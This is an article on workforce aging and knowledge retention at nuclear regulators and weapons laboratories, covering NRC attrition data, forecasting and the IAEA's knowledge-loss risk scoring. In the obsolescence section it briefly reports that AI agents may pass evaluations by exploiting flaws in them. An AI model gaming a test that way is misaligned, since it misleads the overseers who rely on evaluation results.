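# Workforce aging and knowledge retention in nuclear regulators and weapons laboratories

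## What these institutions must know and how they lose it

A nuclear regulator or a nuclear weapons laboratory has to stay technically competent for longer than any of its employees will work there. An engineering career lasts perhaps 40 years. A nuclear facility can take more than a century to go from design to dismantling, according to the *Guide to Knowledge Management Strategies and Approaches in Nuclear Energy Organizations*, a 2022 handbook from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Designers typically gave power plants an operating life of 30 to 60 years, and many owners now plan to extend it, in some cases to 80. Whoever inspects such a plant in its last decade will probably never meet anyone who designed it. Workforce aging, a rise in the share of staff near retirement, makes it harder for employees to pass on what they know. Knowledge retention means keeping that knowledge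 available after they leave.

Nuclear skills are still needed where the industry has stopped growing. According to another IAEA handbook, *Knowledge Management for Nuclear Industry Operating Organizations*, the industry must keep its existing skills for more than fifty years, particularly in countries that plan no new plants. Old reactors still run in those countries, and people will later have to dismantle them and manage the waste. Yet in 2005 UN News' *UN atomic agency steps up efforts to tackle looming shortage* described falling student numbers and universities that were closing their nuclear programs. In a resolution of 20 September 2002, *Strengthening the Agency's Activities Related to Nuclear Science, Technology and Applications*, the agency's member states had already noted growing concern about a shortage of nuclear staff. They agreed that nuclear knowledge needs to be preserved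 whether or not the use of nuclear technology expands.

### The institutions

The IAEA, the intergovernmental agency for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, issues safety standards and, since 2004, has helped member states manage nuclear knowledge. National regulators, not the IAEA, license power plants. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, inspects them and decides whether they may run past their original term. *Human Capital* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, examined the NRC's staffing when the commission had about 3,100 employees and oversaw 103 reactors that generated a fifth of the country's electricity.

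The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. It owns its sites, but contractors run them. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2020) counts nine sites in seven states, including the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia). Every year, each laboratory's director gives the president an independent assessment of the stockpile, including whether a nuclear explosive test is needed to be sure of it. Miller (2025), writing from experience as a former Livermore director, explains in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that these assessments have always been expert judgments rather than proofs. If the staff's judgment gets worse, so will the assessments, even if the paperwork is good.

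The US Navy's reactor program, run jointly by the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers, from design to disposal. It also trains the reactor operators.

AI oversight bodies are public institutions that test, supervise or regulate advanced artificial intelligence. The first government AI institutes date from 2023. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the European Union has the AI Office. The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the body's present name and describes its duties, which are to make voluntary agreements with developers and to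 lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These bodies are too young to face a retirement wave. Like the nuclear institutions, they need independent expert judgment about a dangerous technology, and the systems they must judge change within months.

### Explicit, tacit and critical knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words, drawings, data or code and pass on without personal contact. At a nuclear plant, it includes operating procedures, equipment specifications and engineering drawings.

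Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people have not fully written down, and perhaps cannot. Teaching slides on nuclear knowledge from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, use the standard example of riding a bicycle. The IAEA's examples from nuclear work include the ability to recognize illogical information. An experienced control room operator may see that a set of readings cannot all be right well before working out which one is wrong.

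Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This definition covers both knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been, which the IAEA calls implicit knowledge, and knowledge that may be impossible to write down. Carrigan describes a case of unwritten knowledge in Iran's uranium enrichment program. The engineers had plenty of information about how to build centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, yet many of their machines broke apart. They eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the rotors. The Iranians lacked a one-line instruction to wear gloves. An operator's ability to recognize a false reading is harder to record,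 because even a willing expert with plenty of time may be unable to explain it. A good interviewer can recover a rule about gloves from someone who is about to retire, but the operator's skill probably takes years of working side by side to pass on.

The ICTP slides put the tacit share of workplace knowledge at 90 percent. The IAEA guide reports a consensus among knowledge management professionals that most of the knowledge in any organization is tacit. These claims are better read as practitioners' impressions than as measurements, since knowledge has no countable units. If they are even roughly right, an archive can hold only the smaller part of what an institution needs.

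Critical knowledge is knowledge, explicit or tacit, that is slow or hard to replace and whose loss would impair an organization's main task. If a ferry company has only one mechanic who can keep an old engine running, that mechanic's skill is critical. Knowledge of the timetable is not, because a new employee can learn it in a morning. A nuclear example is an understanding of a plant's design basis, the range of conditions and events that its designers built it to withstand. A regulator whose staff no longer understand the design basis cannot judge whether a proposed change to the plant is safe. The IAEA defines critical knowledge a little more narrowly, tying it to operational safety and commercial performance, though commercial performance has no clear counterpart in a government regulator.

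### Departure, disuse and obsolescence

Institutions lose competence through departure, disuse and obsolescence. Departure is when the people who hold the knowledge leave. Disuse is when they stay but their skills fade from lack of practice. Obsolescence is when they stay and keep their skills, but the technology changes and those skills lose their value.

When an inspector who has visited the same plant for twenty years retires, the successor gets the inspection reports but not the inspector's sense of which managers give straight answers, or which pump has had problems that never quite amounted to a violation. A shortage of inspectors also limits what a regulator can check. Defense One (2019) reported a warning from auditors that further retirements at the NRC could limit its ability to manage cybersecurity risk. To retain an inspector's knowledge, the institution has to act before the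 inspector leaves. It can hire the successor early enough for the two to work together, have the inspector record what can be put into words, or persuade the inspector to stay longer.

The NRC has recently lost many staff with little time to pass on what they knew. At the end of 2024 one third of its staff were eligible to retire, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024). Between January 2025 and 19 April 2026 the commission lost 510 permanent employees, 67 percent of them to retirement, and hired 59. A hiring freeze for much of that period and the government's deferred resignation program, which 112 of the leavers had joined, also contributed to the decline. Jennifer Golder, the chief human capital officer, gave these figures to the commissioners in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026), and said that the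 loss of senior leaders had created a "knowledge vacuum". Supervisors received toolkits to help them gather information quickly. These can probably secure files and contacts, but Golder described losing decades of practice at steering complex decisions through the agency, and that knowledge is mostly tacit.

An institution can lose knowledge through disuse even when nobody leaves. The last American nuclear test, code-named Divider, took place on 23 September 1992 (Spivey, 2022, *Divider, 30 years later*). A designer who joined a weapons laboratory the following year at 25 is now 58 and may retire without seeing a weapon tested. An exit interview with that designer would recover nothing about testing, and a higher salary would not help either. Restoring a skill that has faded from disuse takes practice, or the closest substitute the institution can arrange.

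How far the weapons designers' skills have faded is disputed. Miller, who helped to develop the program that replaced testing, defends it strongly on the ground that today's staff understand the weapons in more detail than their predecessors ever did. Yet Miller also writes that the skills needed to make major modifications to a warhead have "atrophied", after decades in which the laboratories mostly refurbished old designs. This admission is useful evidence because it cuts against the paper's main argument. Staff kept, and even improved, the skills that they went on using. Miller names overconfidence as the laboratories' main risk, since the people who make the judgments may not know what they don't know. Unlike a departure, which shows up in the payroll records within a month, a faded skill may go unnoticed until someone has to use it.

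Some countries that were once excellent at building large civil nuclear facilities then built none for a long time. The IAEA guide reports that many of the specialized skills were lost and are slow and expensive to rebuild. A regulator can lose skills the same way. In 2007 the NRC was waiting for its first applications for construction licenses since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, so an engineer could have spent most of a career there without reviewing one. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Knowledge management in the context of an ageing workforce* recommends new projects as the best way to hand knowledge to young staff. This is sound advice, but a regulator cannot make power companies build reactors to keep its reviewers in practice.

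Disuse and departure also make each other worse. While some veterans of testing remained at work, they could at least describe to younger colleagues what a failed prediction felt like. Brannen's *Nuke Expert Pool Shrinking* reported an estimate by Thomas D'Agostino, then head of NNSA, that the number of nuclear scientists with testing experience was in the low to middle teens, and all of them were due to retire within about five years. Once the last of them leaves, an institution that no longer tests also has no one who can teach testing from experience.

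Obsolescence needs a different remedy. An evaluator at an AI oversight body might be expert at testing models that answer one question at a time. When developers release agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, the old tests measure the wrong thing, even if the evaluator has practiced every week. An agent may also pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it, a problem covered in a post on CAISI's research blog about cheating in agent evaluations. Keeping the evaluator for another ten years or carefully recording the old methods will not fix those methods. The evaluator needs access to the new systems and time to learn them, or new colleagues who already know them.

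Expertise in nuclear institutions also becomes obsolete, but to a lesser degree. Digital instruments and controls have been replacing older equipment in aging plants, and the engineers who install and approve them need knowledge that their predecessors did not have. But they still need the old knowledge too, because they can't fit digital controls safely into a forty-year-old plant without understanding its original design. AI evaluators can be much less sure that what they learned last year will help them with this year's work.

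An institution that misjudges why it is losing knowledge can therefore spend heavily on the wrong remedy. Retention bonuses can slow departures, but they do little to preserve a skill that nobody uses, and in a fast-moving field they may fill senior posts with people whose knowledge is out of date.

### Why people hired together retire together

Age would be a manageable problem if institutions hired at a steady rate. Suppose an office has 300 people, each of whom stays for thirty years. If it hires ten people a year, it also loses ten a year, and there is always someone with fifteen years' experience to step up. If it hires all 300 within five years and then stops, nobody retires for the next 25 years, and then 60 people retire each year for five years. The people who could train replacements all leave within those five years, and there are no mid-career staff to take over from them.

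The American nuclear industry hired in roughly the second way. Utilities built their plants in the 1970s and 1980s and fully staffed them then, Carol Berrigan of the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, told Workforce, a trade publication. Then demand for electricity slowed, Three Mile Island frightened the public, and utilities canceled their orders for new plants, so they had little reason to recruit. The large group hired during the building boom is now facing retirement, and plants find it slow and difficult to hire, train and keep replacements, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *FY 23 ION-Based Approaches to Address Labor and Knowledge Retention* (2024). Many nuclear organizations first became alarmed when an earlier group, the first generation of nuclear professionals, left in large numbers around 2000.

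Retirement figures show this bunching. In its 2007 report, GAO cited an NRC estimate that the share of NRC employees eligible to retire would grow from about 16 percent to about 33 percent by 2010. That share would not double in four years if employees' ages were evenly spread. Worldwide, the International Energy Agency (IEA) finds 1.7 nuclear workers approaching retirement for every young worker who enters, compared with 1.2 in the economy as a whole. That ratio describes the industry more than its regulators, but regulators recruit from the same small pool of engineers and will be looking for replacements in the same years as the companies they inspect.

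## Forecasting who will leave

Because people hired together tend to retire together, an institution can read part of its future in its employees' dates of birth. A forecaster starts with the age profile, meaning the number of staff at each age, and works out how many will qualify for a pension in each coming year. This gives retirement eligibility, the share of staff who could retire by a given date, whether or not they do. How many eligible people actually go is a separate question, and the best guide is the institution's own past. The forecaster then adds the rest of attrition (resignations, transfers, dismissals and deaths) and estimates how many people the institution will hire. The basic accounting is simple:

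staff next year = staff now − departures + hires

This treats a veteran and a new graduate as equals, so it helps to keep a parallel count of relevant experience:

experience next year = experience now + one year for each person who stays − experience of those who leave + experience that new hires bring

Suppose a regulator has 100 engineers with an average of 15 years' experience, or 1,500 years in total. Ten of them retire with 30 years each, and ten graduates with one year each replace them. The regulator still has 100 engineers, but their total experience has dropped to 1,300 years. It lost 300 years and gained only 100, 90 from another year's work by those who stayed and 10 from the graduates. Years of experience are a crude measure because they don't account for skills that go unused. An NRC engineer who spent two decades there without reviewing a construction license still adds 20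 years to the total.

A forecast must also cover enough time to qualify a replacement, because an engineer may give only a month's notice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's apprenticeship program for graduates lasts 18 months. The commission usually advertises it in the fall and the apprentices start the following July, so it takes more than two years from the advertisement to produce a trained employee. Some specialists take longer to train. Mohammed Shuaibi, a regional official, told the commission in June 2025 that full training for in-service inspection, the periodic examination of welds, pipes and reactor vessels, often takes years.

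Average attrition rates are of little use for small teams. About 7 percent of NRC staff leave in a typical year. If five people share a rare specialty and each independently has a 7 percent chance of leaving, the chance that at least one leaves within the year is about 30 percent (1 − 0.93⁵), though nobody can say who it will be. A manager can use the forecast to see that a team is at risk, but still has to decide whose knowledge matters most.

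### Eligible staff who stay

Retirement eligibility is the most quoted figure in this field, but it predicts departures poorly. A third of Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff were eligible to retire at the end of 2024, double the government-wide average, according to FEDweek's *NRC Policies Aid Retention, but Long Process Hampers Recruitment, Says Report*. GAO had projected about the same share for 2010. Attrition between those years was fairly ordinary. Jennifer Golder told the commission in May 2026 that attrition over the past 20 years had ranged from 5 percent to 11 or 12 percent, and had reached 10 percent in only four or five of those years.

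Many eligible people evidently kept working. The NRC had roughly 2,800 full-time-equivalent staff at the start of 2025, so a third would be about 930 people. In 2024, 117 employees retired, or about one in eight of that group. A manager who treated the eligibility figure as a forecast would have expected far more departures. The NRC does collect better information. Its 2024 slides track the average number of years that staff work past eligibility. An agency-wide share can also hide higher shares in particular offices. An earlier NRC audit found that 20 percent or more of staff in some technical offices could retire, when the share across the agency was about 15 percent.

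Retirement eligibility is still useful to know because it shows how many people could leave at short notice. An eligible engineer can already draw a pension, so a new policy they dislike or a good job offer may be enough to make them leave.

Some institutions have rules that make departures predictable. The IAEA's statute requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, and professional staff may normally serve no more than seven years. If everyone stayed for the full seven years and start dates were evenly spread, a seventh of the professionals, about 14 percent, would leave every year, twice the NRC's usual rate. Staff would have served only three and a half years on average, although many recruits bring long experience from national programs. The agency loses familiarity with its own work through this turnover, but its managers know most final departure dates years ahead and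 can advertise a post before it falls vacant.

### Who left the NRC between 2024 and 2026

The NRC had no such notice of what happened in 2025. The table gives its separations by calendar year, from a slide in the NRC's *Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Briefing* (2026).

| Reason for leaving | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 4 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | 117 | 195 | 144 |
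| Resignation | 57 | 160 | 31 |
| External transfer | 55 | 9 | 2 |
| Involuntary (including expired appointments) | 14 | 22 | 5 |
| Death | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 249 | 387 | 182 |

Departures rose by 55 percent in 2025. Retirements rose by two-thirds and resignations almost tripled, while transfers nearly stopped, probably because other federal agencies were also under a hiring freeze. Retirements made up 195 of the 387 departures, so even a perfect forecast of retirements would have missed half the total.

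Other published counts seem inconsistent with these because they cover different groups of people. Greenwald (2026), who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a nuclear energy advocacy group, wrote that over 400 staff left in 2025 and 63 joined. Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell repeated to senators the commission's own figure of 510 departures in 16 months. That figure is lower than the slide's 569 for a slightly shorter period.

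Most of the difference comes from temporary staff. Golder explained that the slide includes them, while the figure of 510 excludes them and the inspector general's office. The two counts contain almost the same number of retirements, 339 on the slide and about 342 (67 percent of 510) in Golder's figures. So the extra people on the slide must nearly all be temporary staff who resigned or whose appointments ran out. Temporary hires probably also explain why Greenwald counted 63 arrivals in twelve months when the commission hired only 59 permanent staff in almost sixteen months.

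Another discrepancy arises because most of the 112 or so employees in the deferred resignation program officially left at the very beginning of January 2026. They had agreed to leave at a later date and went on paid leave in the meantime. Counting them as 2025 departures gives a total above 387, which may be how Greenwald arrived at "over 400".

These corrections slightly weaken the finding about retirements. Roughly 60 of the leavers on the slide were temporary staff, whose departures a long-range forecast would not normally try to predict. Even if all 60 left in 2025, about two-fifths of that year's permanent leavers left for reasons other than retirement. A retirement forecast would therefore have missed between two-fifths and half of the losses, depending on whether temporary staff are counted.

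Deferred resignation also means that some people on the payroll are no longer working. A 2025 NRC list of employees on this kind of leave includes six senior resident inspectors, who lead the commission's permanent inspection teams at power plants, in a single region. They were still counted as employees for months after they had stopped inspecting. The last day of work is therefore the date that matters for a forecast of competence.

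### A planning tool built around retirement

The NRC's planners had a warning about employees leaving for reasons other than retirement well before 2025. The NRC inspector general's *Audit of the NRC's Strategic Workforce Planning Process* (2022) describes an annual planning exercise that looks five years ahead. The software added five years to each employee's retirement eligibility date and converted the result into a score from 1 (unlikely to leave) to 5 (likely to leave).

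Adding five years was a reasonable attempt to allow for people who work past eligibility, but it did not account for those who leave before they can retire. A 35-year-old engineer who was quietly applying for jobs in industry would have seemed among the least likely to leave. A supervisor could change the score if, for example, an employee had mentioned plans to move to another agency, but this was optional, and across 60 job types shared by several offices, staff made no such adjustment 54 percent of the time. Nine of the 13 managers and staff whom the auditors asked said that the process considered only retirement eligibility.

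The auditors then found that roughly half of the people who left in fiscal years 2018 to 2021 had not retired. The proportion was similar in 2024, at 53 percent, so the failure to account for these departures predated the upheaval of 2025. The NRC had the data it needed, since it supplied the figures for a public federal database from which anyone could calculate its attrition.

Workload forecasts were no more reliable. The planning tool listed 79 areas of work more than once, and 31 of them had conflicting predictions of how the workload would change. One manager called the prediction an "educated guess". In fiscal 2021 different offices rated the shortage of resident inspectors as high, medium and low, and one office recorded both a shortage and a surplus. The budget staff made a separate forecast of the workforce. With such unreliable forecasts, the commission could not have worked out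 how many people it would be short, even if it had a precise count of retirements.

The inspector general recommended that planners estimate non-retirement departures. The commission did not dispute the recommendation but has been slow to act on it. In its reply of 10 April 2026, which the NRC OIG published, the commission said it was still "considering recommended approaches" for estimating attrition and promised that the new method would cover both retirements and other departures. It had earlier given target dates of September 2027 and then June 2025. In its latest reply, from August 2026, it gave a target of December 2026. The NRC OIG still lists the recommendation as open, four years after making it.

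The commission can produce a better short-term forecast. In June 2025 Golder presented one for the fiscal year ending that September. It started with the 187 people who had already left, then added 34 who were due to go under the deferred resignation program and 69 who had other known plans. These add up to 290, though Golder gave the total as 291, or 10.8 percent of staff. This method uses what supervisors know about people's intentions, but it only works a few months ahead, which is much too short a time to train anyone.

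### The predicted wave and the losses caused by policy

Better estimates of attrition would have improved the NRC's planning in a normal year, but they would not have enabled it to predict its staffing in 2025. At the end of 2024, a forecaster could have started with 2,800 staff and assumed 249 departures, the same as that year, and about 277 hires, the fiscal 2024 pace by Golder's figures. The forecast for the end of 2025 would have been about 2,830. With the actual 387 departures and Greenwald's figure of 63 hires, the total is about 2,480. Lower hiring accounts for about 210 of the 350-person difference, and extra departures account for about 140. These proportions are rough because the inputs mix calendar with fiscal years and people with full-time equivalents.

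The hiring freeze probably shrank the NRC more in 2025 than the rise in departures did. Public discussion has mostly focused on the people who left, which is the right emphasis when the concern is lost experience, since the missing recruits would have brought little of it. Their absence will matter more in ten years, when the NRC will need staff with a decade of experience.

At the pace of 2024, about 310 people would have left in the 15 months to early April 2026, of whom about 145 would have retired. The slide shows 569 departures and 339 retirements. On this estimate, about 260 departures, a little under half, were in addition to the normal flow. The deferred resignation program can explain at most 112 of these, so the rest must have had other causes. Golder said that leavers most often cited telework flexibility, stress and pay in exit surveys. During the same period, the administration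 had ordered staff back to the office and the commission was planning a reorganization. Some senior leaders left for industry, which would have been hiring whatever the government did, so not every additional loss can be blamed on policy.

Many people were probably reacting to the same events. If 2,800 people each had a 7 percent chance of leaving and decided independently, about 196 would leave in an average year, and luck alone would rarely move that total by more than 30. The actual total of 387 is far outside that range, even allowing for the temporary staff it includes.

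Retirement records make it hard to tell how many departures policy caused, because they list a person who retires two years early in response to a policy simply as a retirement. Many employees were already eligible to retire, and the policies gave many of them a reason to do so. Some who left in January 2026 would otherwise have retired in later years such as 2028, so retirements in those years should be lower. Golder expects attrition to fall back to 7 or 8 percent from 2027. That seems plausible if there is no second deferred resignation program, but the forecast depends on political decisions that cannot be predicted from employees' ages.

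The Energy Department's Office of Environmental Management, which oversees the cleanup of former weapons sites, went through a more extreme version of this. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that the office lost 409 federal staff in fiscal 2025, 312 of them (76 percent) through the deferred resignation program. Its staff fell from 1,272 to 856 between fiscal 2023 and 2025. Almost half of those who left in fiscal 2025 worked in mission-critical occupations.

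A retirement forecast can be of little use in such a year. The office had 19 nuclear engineers at the end of fiscal 2025, after losing 14 in the previous twelve months. Eight of the 19 would become eligible to retire by 2030, so the office had already lost more nuclear engineers in one year than a planner might have expected to lose to retirement over the next five.

The office reported a vacancy rate of 45 percent, measured against the 1,515 staff it said it needed in fiscal 2023. Officials told GAO that they were reassessing that need, and that a lower figure would eliminate some of the vacancies. Lowering the figure would be fair if the office had less work to do, but as of March 2026 it had no plans to change the scope of its work to match its staff. In 2024, when the vacancy rate was 17 percent, GAO had already linked understaffing at the office to delays, cost overruns and workplace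 accidents. GAO recommended a forward-looking workforce plan at the time, but the office had not produced one by March 2026.

NNSA's federal staff, who supervise the contractors at the weapons laboratories, have also shrunk in number. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, reports that the agency has its largest workload since the Cold War. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the agency has lost more staff than it had recently gained and has reduced its oversight of nuclear material security.

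### The case for a smaller NRC

The NRC's leaders have argued that a smaller commission can do the job, whereas the discussion above treats a falling headcount as a loss. Their argument matters because a forecast of staff means little without a forecast of the work. In June 2025 David Wright, then chairman, spoke of becoming a "leaner, more mission-focused agency" and insisted that nobody was asking the staff to compromise safety. In its reorganization plan, the commission expected no compulsory layoffs and relied on natural attrition for efficiency gains. Golder argued that the new structure, with fewer layers of management, would speed up decisions and put technical experts closer to the work that needs them.

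Officials can point to some real savings. In *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026), Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said that AI was shortening the review of license applications. If reviews take months less, the same number of reviewers can complete more of them. The NRC's regional offices now share the examiners who test reactor operators, so each region no longer needs enough of its own to cover its busiest weeks. This is probably the soundest of the arguments, since pooling specialists does reduce the number an organization needs. But it also makes each departure more serious, because it now affects every region. Other savings are small. The commission estimates that letting staff test out of refresher courses saves about 7,400 hours, roughly what four people work in a year.

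Ho Nieh, the current chairman, praised the staff in May 2026 for "incredible results" over the past year despite the departures. That is evidence that a smaller commission can keep its output up for a while, but it is weaker evidence about safety. A flaw that an overstretched reviewer misses may go unnoticed for years, while a late license review is obvious immediately. In the meantime, the commission is relying partly on knowledge that its veterans built up.

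The work is also growing. The commission expects a big increase in applications for advanced reactors, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026), which concludes that the NRC needs to improve how it assesses its workforce needs. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published the same month, senators counted 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents in the commission's current overhaul of its regulations. At the May 2026 briefing, Commissioner Matthew Marzano called the decline in staff "untenable", saying that the workforce was at its lowest in well over a decade and the volume of work had never been higher. A week later, the commissioners gave senators differing views on staffing in the next budget, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC commissioners offer differing views on fiscal 2027 staff budgeting* (2026). By then even the leadership had turned to rebuilding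 the workforce. The hiring freeze had ended in January, another 56 permanent recruits and returning employees were due to start, and the apprenticeship program was about to take its largest group yet, of 30.

Voluntary departures would be a bad way to shrink the NRC, even if a well-organized NRC may need fewer people than it had in 2024, because the people who go are those with a pension or a better offer, whether or not the commission needs them. NRC OIG's *Audit of NRC’s Exercise of Its Early Out/Buyout Authority* (2018) found that an earlier round of early retirements and payments to leave had helped to reshape the workforce, but that managers had set no detailed goals for how many people should go and had not tied the offers to workforce planning. In 2026 Mike King, the executive director for operations, told the commissioners that the agency had done no detailed succession planning for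 about 18 months because it had been busy with the drawdown and the reorganization.

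## Deciding which knowledge is at risk

A forecast of departures gives a manager names and dates, but it can't show which people the institution could replace by advertising the post and which know something that nobody else does. Many nuclear organizations separate the two groups with a scoring method from the IAEA's nuclear knowledge management program.

### The IAEA's program

The program goes back to the 2002 resolution, GC(46)/RES/11, in which member states noted the shortage of nuclear staff. The program's guidance is voluntary. The IAEA's *Nuclear Knowledge Management Challenges and Approaches* (2018) lists its main tasks as developing methods, supporting nuclear education and the exchange of experience, and helping member states preserve what they know. As part of that help, experts visit individual plants and institutes. The agency has also organized conferences on the subject in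 2004, 2007 and 2016. The 2016 conference, in Vienna, drew about 450 people from 61 countries and ten international organizations.

Since 2004 the agency and the ICTP have run a one-week school in Trieste for young professionals who manage nuclear knowledge or soon will. According to the IAEA, it has trained more than 500 people from 80 countries. The IAEA counted 60 participants one year, while the ICTP list for October 2025 has only 12. NSSPI, a nuclear security center at Texas A&M University, has also hosted the school, for 29 people from 26 countries. The IAEA scheduled another there for November 2026, a month after the one planned for Trieste.

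The program has kept publishing. The IAEA's *Lessons Learned Programmes for Effective Knowledge Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2024) is a guide to learning from both good and bad experience. The IAEA's *Publications advanced search* lists two technical reports from 2025, one on performance indicators for knowledge management programs and the other on matching the rigor of training to the job. EUTERP's *New IAEA publication on EduTA* (2025) describes new guidelines, also from 2025, for the agency's reviews of national training in radiation safety. In July 2026 the agency signed a three-year agreement with the University of Saskatchewan on knowledge management and education, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA, Canadian university collaborate on nuclear education* (2026).

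### Mapping competences

The IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017), an update of a 2006 report, gives the fullest account of the scoring method. The IAEA wrote it mainly for power plants but considers it easy to adapt for regulators and research organizations.

Managers begin with the organization's goals rather than its staff. Under each goal they list the processes that serve it, and under each process the competences it requires and how many people need them. They fill in positions and names last. A regulator might start with the goal of keeping old reactors safe, list the review of license renewals under it, and find that this review requires three people who understand how metal pipes weaken with age. Working in this order takes longer than going through the staff list, but it can reveal a skill that the organization needs and nobody there has.

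The second step is a matrix, with a column for each competence and a row for each employee. The IAEA gives an example for a small unit that runs a control room simulator:

| Competence | People needed | Available now | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Turbine | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Electrical | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Licensing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Instrumentation and control | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The unit has five employees. One is about to retire and two will move to other jobs within six months. One of the two who are moving has three of the five competences, so this departure alone reduces three of the totals. The IAEA describes such versatile people as a reserve of competence, but the unit loses that reserve when they leave.

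The example also seems to contain a mistake. Both of the reactor specialists are leaving, one to retire and the other to move in four months, yet the forecast shows one remaining. The unit will have none unless it replaces one of them. Managers who fill in a matrix for 500 employees should have someone check it, since an error like this could get into a published example with only five.

### Scoring each person

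A matrix shows shortages, but it doesn't distinguish a skill the organization could hire for next month from one that takes five years to learn. The third step therefore gives each employee two scores from 1 to 5: an attrition factor, based on when the person is expected to leave, and a position factor, based on how hard their knowledge would be to replace.

| Score | Attrition factor: expected departure | Position factor: knowledge and replacement |
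|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or next fiscal year | Critical, unique and undocumented; 3–5 years of training and experience; no replacement ready |
| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical, but with some documentation or limited duplication at other sites; 2–4 years |
| 3 | Fourth calendar year | Important, but documented or shared with colleagues; recruits can learn it in 1–2 years |
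| 2 | Fifth calendar year | Procedural or not critical to the mission; good procedures and courses exist; under a year |
| 1 | Sixth calendar year or later | Common; outside recruits need little training |

The two scores are then multiplied:

total risk = attrition factor × position factor

Managers should act immediately on a total of 20 to 25, with a written retention plan that includes due dates and a successor who works alongside the expert. At 16 to 19, they should decide how and when they will find and train a replacement. At 10 to 15, they should look ahead to how they will fill the post, perhaps by recruiting from colleges. At 1 to 9, they need only recognize what the position does and decide whether it will need a replacement. The bands are coarser than they look, because only one possible product, 4 × 4, falls between 16 and 19.

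Suppose a regulator has three employees. Ruth, 64, is the only person who can judge how an old reactor's foundations would behave in an earthquake. She retires in the spring and has written little down, so she scores 5 × 5 = 25. Martin, 62, coordinates license applications. He also retires this year, but his job has clear procedures that a newcomer can learn within months, so he scores 5 × 2 = 10. Nadia, 34, wrote the computer code that the regulator uses to check companies' fuel calculations, and nobody else fully understands it. As far as anyone knows, she has no plans to leave, so she scores 1 × 5 = 5.

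The formula rates Ruth correctly. But it puts Nadia in the lowest band, below Martin, although losing her would do far more damage. The attrition factor uses an expected departure date when it should use the probability of leaving, a flaw the NRC's planning tool also had. If Nadia is as likely to leave as the average NRC employee, at 7 percent a year, there is about a 30 percent chance that she will leave within five years.

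The IAEA corrects for this by recommending a retention plan for every employee with a position factor of 5, because such people may be promoted, transfer or resign, though it gives first priority to those near retirement. The recommendation covers Nadia and also fixes a timing problem that the report does not discuss. An irreplaceable expert who will retire in the fourth calendar year from now scores 3 × 5 = 15, which is below the threshold for immediate action. A year later the score rises to 20, but by then the regulator has two or three years left to train a successor who may need five.

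The correction is easy to miss because it comes after the formula and does not change it, so a manager who sorts a spreadsheet by total score will still find Nadia near the bottom. The correction also leaves out people with a position factor of 4, whose replacements need up to four years of training and who score only 4 if they have announced no plans to leave. Managers would probably do better to sort by position factor first and use departure dates only to decide whose plan to write first.

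Palo Verde, a large nuclear power plant in Arizona, does something close to this. Its managers rate how unique and how critical each employee's knowledge is, without scoring the departure date, and write action plans for the people at highest risk. The plant found employees who were nowhere near retirement but whose knowledge it could not easily replace. The list is short enough that even a busy management team can write the plans and follow them up. In 2013 it had 20 high-risk employees out of 2,254.

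### Good employees and irreplaceable ones

Martin's rating could be wrong in a different way. Suppose he is excellent at his job and his supervisor, who dreads losing him, gives him a position factor of 4. His total rises from 10 to 20, and he now competes with Ruth for the time of the few people who can train successors. An employee can be outstanding at work that many others could do adequately. The IAEA warns that managers tend to rate high performers as having unique and critical knowledge, and recommends that the whole management team review the ratings together. The IAEA does not mention the opposite mistake, but it seems just as likely. A supervisor may underrate a quiet technician of average ability who is the last person to remember why a valve was moved in 1994.

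A second scale in the same report helps with both errors because it rates where else the knowledge exists, regardless of how well the person performs. At level 1, the knowledge is documented and more than one person in the department has it. At level 3, it is undocumented and only the department has it within the company, but other companies in the industry have it too. At level 5, it is undocumented and no one else in the industry has it. The IAEA suggests using this scale in an employee self-assessment, which takes much less time than the full procedure. In the version with ready-made forms, however, employees receive the forms only after giving notice, which leaves little time to act on the answers.

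The South Ukraine power plant tried the IAEA's method in three departments and found that the position factor conflates two things. Some positions, such as senior manager, are critical whoever holds them, while others are unremarkable but held by someone with rare knowledge. The plant's team concluded that managers should score these separately. It also found that the urgent risks were in technical support, where several specialists each knew particular systems and the procedures were unclear. Control room operators, whose work matters most directly to safety, were not the main concern because they had detailed procedures, thorough training and reserves of qualified staff.

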